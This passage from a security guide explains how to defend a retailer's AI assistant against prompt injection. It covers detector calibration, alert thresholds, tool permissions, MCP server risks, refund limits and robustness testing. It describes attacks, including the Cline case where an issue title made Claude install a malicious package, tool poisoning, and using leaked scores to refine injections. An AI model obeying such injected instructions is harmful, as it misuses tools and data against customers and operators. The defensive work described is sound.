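5. A calibration step converts the raw score into a probability.
6. The software compares the probability with the thresholds for this route. It keeps the score and compares it again if the model later calls the refund tool, for which the threshold is lower.
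7. It allows the request, restricts it, sends it to an employee or blocks it. A restricted chat continues without the refund tool.
8. It logs the score and the decision.

The detector and the model need to receive the same input. If the software shrinks a large photo before extracting text for the detector but sends the original to the model, pale letters may disappear from the detector's copy and remain legible in the model's. Even with identical copies, text extraction can't catch pixel changes that contain no words.

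Long documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. Many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text, so the software divides an attachment into passages and keeps the highest score. If each harmless passage has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, a harmless attachment with 20 passages has an 18 percent chance. A threshold that works for chat messages could therefore block too many long attachments.

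Some developers ask a second language model whether a message is an attack. This detector can recognise unusual phrasing, but its input includes the attacker's text, which may contain an instruction to answer "no". The retailer should restrict the detector to a fixed set of answers, as it does with the model that examines photos.

Detectors often check only what users type into the chat window. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes systems that check user input rigorously but have little coverage of tool outputs, retrieved content, messages between agents and stored memory. FINOS's *User App Model Firewalling Filtering* recommends filtering wherever data crosses from one trust zone to another. The retailer would therefore run the detector on each e-mail before adding it to the index of past correspondence, and again when a search retrieves it. If the detector has been updated in between,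 the second check may catch something the first missed.

### What a score means

Scores from different products aren't comparable, and a high score can mean a likely attack in one product and an unlikely one in another. *Prompt injection*, Cloudflare's documentation for a commercial detector, uses low scores for likely attacks and scores from 50 to 99 for input that is unlikely to be an attack. Cloudflare suggests blocking input that scores below 30 for most applications. If an engineer switched to a detector that gives attacks high scores but kept the old rule, the system would block ordinary customers and admit attackers.

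A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of an attack only if the score is calibrated, which means that it matches the observed frequency of attacks. About 90 percent of inputs that score 0.9 would then turn out to be attacks. NHIMG notes that some tools produce numbers that resemble probabilities, while others only rank inputs or use the vendor's own formula.

A detector's calibration depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a vendor calibrated its detector on a collection of messages, half of which were attacks. A score of 0.9 there means odds of nine to one that the message is an attack. The starting odds were one to one, so the evidence in the message multiplied them by nine. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's requests is an attack, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 percent. The vendor's score was correct for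 its own collection but is about a hundred times too high for the retailer.

The remedy is to calibrate on the retailer's own traffic:

1. Collect several weeks of requests with their raw scores.
2. Have people label a sample as attacks or harmless messages without seeing the scores.
3. Group the labelled requests by score and calculate the share of attacks in each group.
4. Fit a curve through those shares and use it to convert new scores.

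A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten attacks, which is too few. It is more efficient to label all the high-scoring requests and a random sample of the rest, then weight that sample to represent all the requests it came from. The low-scoring sample is tedious to label, but without it the retailer would never find the attacks to which its detector gives low scores.

### How many alerts are real

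At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The person reading the alerts mainly needs to know how many of them are real, and neither rate measures that.

The table compares two thresholds for the same detector on a hypothetical 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A higher score means a more suspicious input.

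| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.7% | About 62% |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 200 |

At the low threshold, the detector raises 10,940 alerts, and more than nine in ten are false even though it flags only 1 percent of harmless requests. Harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1, so even 1 percent of them is more than the total number of attacks. The high threshold produces about 9,500 fewer false alarms but misses another 150 attacks.

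If the retailer's 2,000 daily conversations contain five requests each, it takes 100 days to reach a million requests. The low threshold would then produce about 109 alerts a day, which would take about five and a half hours to read at three minutes each. The high threshold would produce 13 alerts a day, which would take about 40 minutes. Staff who find that nine alerts in ten are false will probably start dismissing them without reading them, so the low threshold's extra 150 detections may go unread.

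Odds make it quick to redo this calculation for another route. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of an attack. The factor is 95 for the low threshold and 1,600 for the high one. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, an alert at the low threshold raises the odds to 95 to 999, which is the 8.7 percent in the table. If one e-mail in 100 were an attack, an alert at the low threshold would raise the odds to 95 to 99, and almost half the alerts from the mailbox would be real. The retailer could reasonably use the low threshold for e-mail and the high one for chat.

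The same arithmetic explains why a vendor's figures can look much better than the results in use. In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99 percent of the alerts at the low threshold would be real. In the shop, where attacks are much rarer, only 8.7 percent of the same detector's alerts are real.

### Thresholds for each route and action

A single threshold for the whole assistant would treat a question about opening hours the same as a refund. Under the OWASP AI Exchange, decision rules can choose between no action, an automated response (such as filtering, slowing or blocking) and follow-up by a person. A calibrated score helps the retailer set these rules, because the retailer can use it to estimate the expected loss and compare that with the cost of the response.

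Suppose having an employee review a request costs $5 in staff time and delay, and the employee always recognises an attack. Review is worthwhile when the probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds $5. The losses below are invented.

| What the assistant is about to do | Loss if the request is an attack | Review from a score of |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours | $0.10 | Never |
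| Issue a refund | $50 | 10% |
| Send order details by e-mail | $5,000 | 0.1% |

If employees recognised only half the attacks, each review would prevent half as much loss, and the threshold for refunds would rise to 20 percent.

The last row shows a case where a detector should not be the main control. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the average calibrated score is also 0.1 percent, so employees would have to read every e-mail that scores above average. The control in the threat register, software that sends order details only to the address on the order, greatly reduces the potential loss. The detector can then have a higher threshold and serve as a second check.

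Restricting a chat is less burdensome than reviewing it. If the retailer turns off the refund tool at a score of 3 percent, most affected customers are harmless, but many of them only wanted to know where their parcel was and won't notice. Those who wanted a refund need a way to reach an employee. Blocking makes sense only at high scores, since it stops the whole conversation.

Photos involve a second kind of score, the image model's confidence in its own answer of "damaged" or "undamaged". In an entry on weaknesses in automated recognition, MITRE suggests calling in a person or a fallback program when confidence is abnormally high or low compared with the model's expected performance. Abnormally high confidence is easy to overlook as a warning sign, but someone who edits a photo until the model labels an intact mug "damaged" may produce an image that gets a higher confidence score than a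 genuine photo of a broken mug.

### Logging detections

ETSI's standard recommends log analysis but does not require it. For a detector, however, log analysis provides most of the value, because the retailer needs the records to calibrate scores and find missed attacks.

The OWASP AI Exchange lists what an alert should contain: a unique identifier, a timestamp, the type of threat, the source, the severity, the context of the request and response, and a description of the behaviour. The retailer should add the raw score, the calibrated score, the threshold, and the versions of the detector and the calibration curve. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a rise in scores after an update came from more attacks or from a change in the software.

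Requests that the detector allows also need a log entry, even if it contains only the score and a reference to the conversation. If the payments manager discovers an undeserved refund two weeks later, the retailer can then check how the attack scored. If it scored just below the threshold, a lower threshold might help; if it scored close to zero, the classifier needs new training examples. AWS warns that teams often record filtering decisions with too little context to notice when a filter is getting worse.

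These logs contain customers' messages and photos, which are personal data, so the retailer needs a retention period and restricted access. It could keep scores for a year and delete low-scoring messages after a month. The calibration team would have to label its random sample before then.

### Keeping scores from callers

The OWASP AI Exchange lists "Obscure Confidence" among the controls that reduce the information a system gives out. The control is there because an attacker can use a confidence score to tell whether a change to the input helped.

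An attacker might have five options for each word in a 20-word message that scores 0.95. If the system returns the score and each word affects it independently, the attacker can test the options one word at a time and keep the best, which takes at most 100 attempts. Without any feedback, there would be 5^20 combinations to try, or about 95 trillion. Real attacks fall between these extremes, because words interact and a refusal also gives the attacker some information. Still, returning the score could turn an impractical search into one that fits within an account's daily limit.

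For the same reason, neither the detector's scores nor the image model's confidence should leave the retailer's servers. A score can leak even if it isn't displayed in the chat window. An application might forward the detector's complete reply to the browser, where anyone can read it with the built-in developer tools, or show a different refusal for each range of scores. Putting the score into the model's prompt is also risky, because a customer could ask the model to repeat it.

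AIUC-1's filtering control includes, as a supplemental item, telling users when the system has blocked their input. The retailer can do this without revealing the score, or which word or rule caused the block, by saying that it couldn't process the message and offering a contact form. Employees who handle complaints should see the score, since they may have to explain or correct a wrong decision.

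Hiding the scores doesn't help if the attacker can use the same model or a similar one, a limit the OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges for this whole group of controls. If the retailer buys a widely available detector, an attacker can open an account with the vendor, use the scores there to refine a message, and send the retailer only the finished version.

### Reading a detector's test results

A detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold. The two columns in the earlier table describe the same detector, but they could be mistaken for two products, one advertised with 95 percent detection and the other with 0.05 percent false positives.

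The number of harmless messages in the test also matters. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of messages. With 80 percent of attacks caught, only 21 percent of alerts would be real at that rate, compared with 62 percent at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. To support a claim of 0.05 percent, the tester would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. These should come from real customers of a similar business, because people who complain about refunds write things like "ignore my last message" and "you must approve this", which may not appear in a collection of encyclopaedia questions.

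Testing laboratories have begun to publish methods for independent comparisons. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a test plan published through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, covers direct, indirect and multimodal prompt injection. When a laboratory reports results under such a plan, the retailer should look for a separate figure for each route, because an overall rate could come mostly from typed attacks, which are the easiest to write in large numbers. It should also check whether the testers adapted their attacks to the detector or only replayed known ones.

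### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Guardrails here include detectors, policies and monitoring. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026). His December 2025 manuscript gives the full argument.

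The first theorem concerns an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence about the weather and the words "Ignore this". A "checker" is a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

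1. Choose a large number *n*, such as a million, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. The statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
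4. This program is short. The number *n* takes up about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 for a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, say 10,000 bits.
5. A program of about 10,020 bits would therefore output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

The steps above don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify a truth about the length of programs that output a prompt, but a detector can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, if a filter blocks every message, the theorem still holds, but no attack gets through. Such a filter is useless, so NIST's claim must be about guardrails that let customers write more or less freely, but the proof contains no condition about usefulness.

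A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But with 100 possible characters, there are 10^4,000 different messages of 2,000 characters, the limit suggested earlier for the chat window, and Vassilev points out that no organisation could test every string that fits into a modern model. The theorem's proof is also weak in one of its two cases, where the chosen statement is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker can't verify the statement, but the theorem promises a true statement.

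The way language models work supports NIST's practical conclusion better than the Gödel-based proof does. The models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, and nobody has a complete description of the sentences that might make a model misbehave. For these reasons, an assessor should reject a supplier's claim that its detector stops all prompt injection. The proof is not a reason to do without a detector, because it gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

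Vassilev recommends having red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) search constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails continuously, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The retailer can also keep the refund cap low enough that a successful attack earns little. But attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon try it on others, according to Vassilev, so a shop with a popular detector may face attacks that someone else paid to develop.

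Continuous updating requires the retailer to add each newly discovered attack to the detector's test set, measure both error rates again after every change, and recalibrate when the mix of traffic shifts. The payments manager also needs a switch that turns off automatic refunds without shutting down the chat. If an unfamiliar attack starts getting past the detector on a Saturday night, employees can then approve refunds by hand until the engineers understand why.

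## Securing plugins, tools and the servers that offer them

Even a well-calibrated detector lets some attacks through, and the damage they do depends on which tools the assistant has. A misled model can only produce bad text if it has no tools, but it can trigger a payment if it has a refund tool.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken.

1. The application has already put a definition of each tool into the model's input. The definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts.
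2. The model generates structured text such as `issue_refund(order="48213077", item=2, reason="damaged")`.
3. The application recognises this text as a tool call and checks it against the schema.
4. The application sends the request to the payment service with the retailer's credential.
5. The payment service verifies the credential, pays the refund and returns a result, which the application adds to the model's input.

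The model never holds the credential, and an attacker doesn't need to steal it. The problem is in step 4, where the application attaches the retailer's authority to a request that a customer's words helped to produce. The payment service confirms that the retailer's software may issue refunds, but it can't detect that the customer falsely claimed the assistant was in test mode. This is the confused deputy problem, and stronger passwords or encryption don't solve it because the request does come from the retailer.

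The usual remedy is to give each request only the permissions of the person who made it. A customer can't issue a refund but can apply for one on their own order. The tool should therefore accept refund applications, which ordinary software grants or refuses.

### From insecure plugins to excessive agency

OWASP's first Top 10 for LLM applications, in 2023, had separate entries for "insecure plugin design" and "excessive agency". The plugin entry covered plugins that accepted unchecked input or had weak access control. By 2025, OWASP had dropped that entry but kept excessive agency, which has since risen to third place.

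The change shifts the focus from how well a tool is written to whether the assistant should have it. A refund tool can validate every argument and still be too powerful for an assistant that only needs to track parcels. The old entry remains useful to reviewers, because a narrow permission doesn't help if the tool passes its arguments straight into a database command.

According to Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026), OWASP's 2025 definition covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs. Only manipulated outputs need an attacker, so a control that depends on recognising an attack would miss part of the risk.

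Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly, in a statement that the OWASP GenAI Security Project published with the 2026 list. Zenity supports the project and sells security for agents, so its endorsement isn't independent. Still, the argument for limiting what an agent can do doesn't rely on the ranking.

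In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entries, and the first five are the most relevant to tools.

| Entry | Risk | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is working towards | An e-mail turns a parcel enquiry into a request for someone's address |
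| ASI02, tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The assistant refunds an undamaged mug |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses or leaks credentials, or gains further access | A lookup for one customer runs with staff rights |
| ASI04, supply chain | A compromised tool, prompt or plugin changes behaviour or exposes data | A courier's tracking tool starts collecting addresses |
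| ASI05, unexpected code execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | None, as long as the assistant has no tool that runs code |

OWASP links the first four to incidents or published exploits. One tool misuse case involved Amazon Q, and one supply chain case involved GitHub's MCP server. A separate OWASP scoring system for agents also puts tool misuse first among its core risks. It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, and raises the score for factors specific to agents. That suits the refund tool, where a minor flaw in a form could become serious once a model fills in the form automatically.

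### What the requirements say about tools

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 is the most direct requirement. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and system operators "shall" grant it only the permissions its functions require and assess the risk of those permissions. An assessor can test this by asking what would stop working without each permission. If the order tool's database account can change delivery addresses, but no function of the assistant changes them, the retailer doesn't meet the provision.

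Tools from other companies come under provision 5.1.2-4 on external components, which also applies to the supplier's model. In 5.1.2-7, which covers the companies themselves, ETSI says a developer or operator who works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. A courier's refusal to adopt EN 304 223 therefore doesn't rule out using its tracking tool.

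According to Beard's summary of AISVS 1.0, chapter 9, on agents, includes execution budgets, human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation, agent identity, runtime authorisation and a way to shut the agent down. Chapter 10, on MCP, includes lists of approved MCP servers, access-token checks on each request, authorisation for each tool and screening of tool replies.

Much of the commentary predates version 1.0, so the requirement numbers it cites may be out of date. In OWASP's stable release, 9.4.3 covers rotating agent credentials, but in an earlier draft it covered tamper-evident audit logs. A supplier who submits a log archive as evidence for "9.4.3" may have followed the draft in good faith without showing anything about its credentials. The chapter's title also changed. A draft called *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* sets the aim that agents execute only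 "authorized, intended, and bounded actions", which still describes the purpose of the controls below well.

*AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a page for an open-source testing tool, lists AIUC-1's two controls on tool calls: restricting unsafe calls (D003) and third-party testing (D004). The page claims that the tool's tests cover 100 percent of the reliability domain, which includes both controls. However, a company that runs the tool on its own agent hasn't obtained a third-party test.

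### Listing and approving tools

A company can't limit tools it doesn't know about, so tools belong in the asset inventory that ETSI requires. Each record should give the tool's owner, its version, the data it reads, the changes it can make, the credential it uses and its approval date. The inventory should include tools that the model's supplier switches on by default, such as web search.

A company should review the tool itself before approving it. Open Security Architecture, which publishes security design patterns, recommends reviewing the source code of community tools and finding out what data a tool processes and where. For tools written in-house, it calls for tests of input validation, authorisation, error handling and resistance to injection.

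Popularity is a poor substitute for that review. Trend Micro's *スターの数では守れない* ("star counts won't protect you") analysed 9,695 public MCP servers and found 4,982 security problems across 2,259 of them (about 23 percent). Servers with a verification badge had nearly as many problems on average as those without one. The problems included arbitrary file access and system command injection, and several often occurred together. These are ordinary programming faults, so a code review would find many of them.

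Tools also change after they are approved. A draft HITRUST requirement applies change control to language model tools, and its suggested test is to examine a sample of agents, skills and plugins. The retailer could prepare by keeping the approval record and test results for each version of the refund tool.

### Limiting what a call can contain

A typed schema specifies the form of each argument. The refund tool could require an eight-digit order number, an item number from the order and one of three reasons: "damaged", "missing" or "late". Software must enforce the schema because a model can generate arguments that don't fit it. The software should also reject unknown fields instead of ignoring them, so that an unexpected "amount" field produces an alert.

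The arguments that a tool's schema leaves out matter more than the format of those it includes. If a refund tool has no argument for the amount, software calculates the refund from the item's price, and an attacker can't persuade the model to enter €900. If it has no argument for a bank card, the money can only go back to the card used for the purchase. The customer's identity should come from the login session, never from the model.

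Checking a refund request against a schema doesn't show whether the mug is broken, because an undeserved request has exactly the same form as a legitimate one. The call still needs the checks that follow.

### Least privilege for each task

*V6. エージェントとプラグイン (Agents and Plugins)*, a chapter of an earlier OWASP standard in Japanese translation, says that an agent that does several jobs shouldn't be able to use one task's tools while working on another. An agent handling a parcel enquiry, for example, needs the order tool but not the refund tool.

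If the model decides from the chat which task is under way, an attacker can mislead it into selecting "refund" and so obtain the refund tool. It would be safer for the retailer to offer the tool only after a logged-in customer presses a "Report a problem with this item" button, which also sets the order and the item before the model generates anything. An instruction injected into a help page can't trigger the button, and a dishonest customer who presses it gains only the chance to apply for a refund on something they bought.

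### Credentials and authorisation

Many early integrations give an assistant one service account with broad permissions and rely on the prompt to restrict it. The prompt may tell the model to "show customers only their own orders", but the database doesn't enforce that instruction and will return any order the account can read.

The alternative is a short-lived token issued when the customer logs in. It identifies the customer and lists what the assistant may do on their behalf, such as read their orders and apply for refunds on them. Before returning anything, the order system checks that this customer owns the order. If a prompt injection makes the model request another customer's order, the system refuses.

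Customers who write by e-mail haven't logged in, so the software can't issue a customer token for them. The mailbox therefore needs its own account, with fewer rights than the chat has. Denying that account permission to issue refunds, instead of adding an instruction to the prompt, enforces the register's rule that e-mail can't trigger them.

The decision on whether a particular call may go ahead belongs outside the model. Open Security Architecture recommends two checks. One confirms that the agent may use the tool, and the tool independently verifies that the request is valid. The second check should not rely on the permissions the agent claims to have. For a refund, the software asks:

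- Does the order belong to the customer in the token?
- Has the courier delivered it, or has its delivery date passed?
- Has the retailer already refunded the item?
- Is the amount within the limits for this customer and for the shop?

None of these questions involves the wording of the chat, so rewording an attack can't change the answers. Judging whether the mug is broken still relies on the customer's photo and word, so amounts need a limit as well.

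### Isolation and the Cline case

Isolation limits what else an attacker can reach through a tool. The refund tool should run separately from the order tool, hold only its own credential and connect only to the payment service. That way, an error in the software that reads parcel data can't expose the refund credential.

A low-risk task can endanger a critical one when the two share resources, as in a case from February 2026. The GitHub project for Cline, an AI coding tool, used Anthropic's model Claude to process reports that anyone could submit. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could make Claude install a malicious package. The package could then tamper with a cache of files that automated jobs reuse, and through it reach the credentials for publishing Cline's extension. Someone with those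 credentials could have sent a harmful update to the extension's users, who had no part in the exchange with Claude.

The attack depended on two missing restrictions. A job that reads reports from strangers doesn't need to install software, so removing that permission would have stopped the attack at the first step. The publishing job also relied on a cache that the report-reading job could alter. With separate caches and credentials, the malicious package could have disrupted report processing but not releases. Filtering titles would have been a weaker fix, because an attacker can word a title in many ways.

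The retailer has a similar arrangement if the assistant writes summaries to a customer record and the refund software later reads "damage confirmed" from that record. Even without permission to make payments, the assistant could cause one by changing data that a more powerful program relies on.

### Limits on actions and human approval

An agent that runs in a loop can repeat a mistake quickly. An execution budget limits how many tool calls the agent can make or how much money it can spend on one task. A circuit breaker stops a tool when something looks wrong, such as ten refused refunds in a minute. These limits differ from those at the endpoint because one message within a customer's daily allowance can trigger several tool calls.

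Above some amount, an employee should decide. The approval has to apply to the exact action, or an attacker can obtain consent for one thing and use it for another. Suppose an employee approves a refund of €80, and the model then generates a new call for €800. A system that recorded only "refund approved" would pay it. The following sequence prevents that:

1. The model generates an application for a refund.
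2. Software calculates the amount and stores the application with a unique number, the order, the item, the amount and the receiving card.
3. The approval screen displays those stored values, not a description that the model wrote.
4. The employee approves or refuses.
5. Software carries out the stored application once, without another call from the model. Any change to a value requires a new approval, and an unused approval expires after a day.

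Running the application only once matters because networks fail. If the payment service pays but its reply gets lost, software that tries again could pay twice.

It isn't obvious which actions need approval under AISVS. An earlier draft required it for privileged or irreversible actions and gave financial transfers as an example. Read literally, that would include a €12 refund. Beard's summary of version 1.0 refers to "high-impact actions", which leaves more room for judgement. The retailer should write down why it considers small refunds low-impact and agree this with its assessor before the review. Holding each automatic refund for 24 hours would strengthen the case, since staff could cancel it during that time.

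### Checking replies from tools

Software should reduce a tool's reply to known fields before it enters the model's input, as the threat register already specifies for the courier's data. Errors should likewise reach the model only as fixed codes. Even if a tool's normal replies contain only dates and status codes, an error message that says "no parcel found for" and repeats the search text can pass an attacker's instructions to the model.

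Some tools, such as a search of the help pages, have to return free text. AISVS requires MCP replies to be screened, which covers this case, but screening has the same error rates as any other detector. A safer arrangement also removes the refund tool for the rest of a task once the model has read free text from an outside source. The customer can start a new refund application from the button.

### Servers that use the Model Context Protocol

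The retailer's two tools run on its own systems, and the application can call them directly. It needs MCP only if the retailer wants to connect it to tools that other organisations offer through MCP. According to Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025), the protocol replaces separate integrations for each platform with one standard interface. Suppose a courier offers an MCP server with a parcel-tracking tool. The retailer's application connects to the server through a component called a client, requests the list of tools and puts their definitions into the model's input.

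The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection but doesn't make the server trustworthy. Prediction Guard's *MCP server security checklist* quotes the specification as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The company that builds the application has to enforce them.

*Authorisation.* MCP bases authorisation on OAuth 2.1, a widely used method for letting one program act for a user in another without sharing the user's password. Authorisation is optional in the November 2025 edition of the protocol, so a server can follow MCP and still accept requests from anyone. A buyer should therefore ask whether the server uses authorisation. If it does, the client names the server it wants a token for, and that server must check that the token was meant for it.

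*Passing tokens through.* Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids a server from forwarding the token it receives from a client to another service, and a server must not accept tokens issued for someone else. Suppose the courier's server accepted a token for the retailer's order system and passed it on. The token would be valid, so the order system couldn't distinguish the courier's server from the retailer's application. Its logs would record the wrong caller, and anyone who broke into the courier's server could collect tokens that work elsewhere. The server should obtain its own token for the second service.

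*Consent.* The confused deputy problem also affects MCP servers that act as a proxy for another service. Such a proxy may use a single identity at that service for all its clients. Once a user has approved the proxy, they may not see the approval page again, because the browser remembers the choice. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link, and the service may then grant access because of the earlier approval. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client separately.

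*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) defines tool poisoning as indirect prompt injection in which the instructions are in a tool's metadata, such as its description. The description enters the model's input as soon as the application loads the tool, so a poisoned tool can influence the use of other tools without running. For example, the courier's description might tell the model to include the customer's full order history in every tracking request. An employee who sees only the tool's name on an approval screen would miss this instruction. The reviewer has to read the full text that goes to the model, and it is safer still for the retailer to write its own descriptions.

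A server can present a harmless tool definition for approval and replace it later. To detect this, the application can store a cryptographic hash of the approved definition, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, and compare it with the current definition's hash each time it loads the tool. If the two differ, the tool stays off until someone reviews the new version. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components that they supply to others but not for tool definitions, so this check would be the retailer's own rule. The courier can also change the program behind a remote tool without changing its definition. The hash would not detect this, so the application must still restrict what it sends and check what comes back.

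*Server identity.* An attacker can give a server a name that resembles a trusted server's. The application should connect only to servers on an approved list, each at a fixed address, and should encrypt the connection and verify the server's certificate. It should also record which server each tool comes from. Otherwise, if two servers offer a tool called "track_parcel", a call could go to the wrong one.

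For the tracking tool, this means the courier's server receives a parcel number and returns a status and a date. It gets no customer name and no token for the retailer's systems. If the server became hostile, it could misreport where parcels are, and a false "lost" status could lead to some undeserved refunds. It couldn't issue refunds itself or read the order database.

The protocol's guidance changed between its June and November 2025 editions, so a supplier that claims to follow it should name the edition. OWASP's Top 10 for MCP is an awareness list, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is a draft. Both are useful for ideas but are weak grounds for a contractual claim.

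### What the Agent Control Standard adds

AISVS helps a reviewer check whether a control exists, whereas OWASP's Agent Control Standard (ACS) concerns enforcement while the agent is running. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, which received ACS as a donation, says the standard extends existing guidance on identity, governance and testing toward "practical runtime enforcement".

The difference matters when a system changes between reviews. An assessor might confirm in March that every refund passes through the authorisation check, and in April an engineer might add a store credit tool and forget to connect it to that check. A checklist would reveal the omission only at the next review, whereas a component that intercepts every tool call and refuses unknown tools would block the new tool the first time it was called.

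Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, likewise recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail and placing enforceable controls on what it can access and do. The ACS announcement states the standard's purpose but doesn't list its requirements. A contract that requires "conformity with ACS" should therefore cite a version and specific provisions, and the retailer has no reason to delay its own authorisation check until products support the standard.

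### The refund tool and its greatest daily loss

The controls above give the refund tool the following permissions. All amounts are illustrative.

| Question | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who can start an application? | A logged-in customer, with the button on an order |
| What does the model supply? | The reason, from a list of three |
| What does software supply? | Customer, order, item, amount and receiving card |
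| What can happen automatically? | Refunds up to a total of €50 per customer in any 30 days |
| What needs an employee? | Everything above that total |
| What is the shop's limit? | €3,000 of automatic refunds and €4,000 of approved refunds in any 24 hours |
| What can the tool never do? | Pay a different card, refund an item twice or change an order |

The €50 limit applies to a customer's total because a limit on each refund would be easy to evade. Someone who bought ten items at €40 each could get all €400 refunded, one item at a time, without approval.

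To find the greatest possible loss, we assume that an attacker completely controls the model and makes it request a refund at every opportunity. The shop still has 2,000 conversations a day with five requests each. We allow one refund per request and ignore the check against real orders, which would lower the first two results in the table.

| Limits on automatic refunds | Calculation | Greatest loss in 24 hours |
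|---|---|---|
| €50 per refund | 2,000 × 5 × €50 | €500,000 |
| €50 per customer in 30 days | 2,000 × €50 | €100,000 |
| The same, plus €3,000 for the whole shop | The shop's limit | €3,000 |

The limit per customer restrains an individual cheat, who would need ten accounts with delivered orders to take €500 in a month. It does little against an attack that spreads to many customers or enters through a shared help page. The shop's limit caps the loss from those attacks however effective they are, so the retailer can state the maximum loss without knowing the attack success rate.

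The figure doesn't include refunds that employees approve. If false claims also misled employees, and they approved every application up to their limit, the total would rise by €4,000 to €7,000, but a fooled model alone can't cause that increase.

Choosing the shop's limit involves a trade-off. Suppose 3 percent of the daily conversations lead to an honest automatic refund averaging €25. That is 60 refunds, or €1,500, so a limit of €3,000 covers a day with twice as many. When the limit runs out, customers have to wait for an employee, but they aren't refused. An attacker could use up the limit just to cause a queue, although this would take at least 60 customers' full allowances.

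A single attack can also cost more than the daily limit. If an attack began at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the limit would have renewed twice and the loss could reach €9,000. An alert at half the limit would help, because the shop normally reaches €1,500 only at the end of the day. If the alert arrives at ten in the morning, the payments manager can switch off automatic refunds before most of the money is gone.

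## Testing adversarial robustness

The shop-wide limit caps the loss from refunds even if every attack succeeds, but no similar limit applies to the harm from sending a customer's address to a stranger. A control can also do harm by blocking honest customers. The retailer therefore needs to measure both how often attacks succeed and how well the assistant still does its ordinary work.

### Who must test, and when

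ETSI divides the duty to test between two roles, and the retailer holds both. One round of tests could probably meet the duties of both roles if it covers the system customers will use, including its retrieval and tools.

| Provision or control | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI 5.2.5-1 ("shall") | Developer | Before release |
| ETSI 5.2.5-2 ("shall") | Operator, with the developer's support | Before deployment |
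| ETSI 5.2.5-2.1 ("should") | Independent testers with skills relevant to the system | No interval |
| ETSI 5.4.1-2 ("should") | Developer | After every major update, as for a new model version |
| AIUC-1 C002 | The company itself | Before deploying any change that needs formal review |
| AIUC-1 B001 | Qualified third parties | No interval |
| AIUC-1 D004, on tool calls | Qualified third parties | At least every three months |

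None of these ETSI provisions specifies an attack, a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. The one that comes closest to covering prompt injection is Provision 5.2.5-4.1, under which developers "should" check that a model's outputs don't give users unintended influence over the system.

The AIUC-1 rows follow LatticeFlow's copy of the 2026-01 version. B001 covers adversarial inputs and prompt injection, and requires the test programme to align with a recognised threat taxonomy. D004 matters just as much for the refund tool because it covers unauthorised actions and has a deadline.

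Chapter 11 of OWASP's AISVS 1.0 is devoted to adversarial robustness. A reviewer assessing a system at Level 2 needs an answer for each Level 1 and Level 2 requirement in that chapter, so one overall success rate is not enough evidence.

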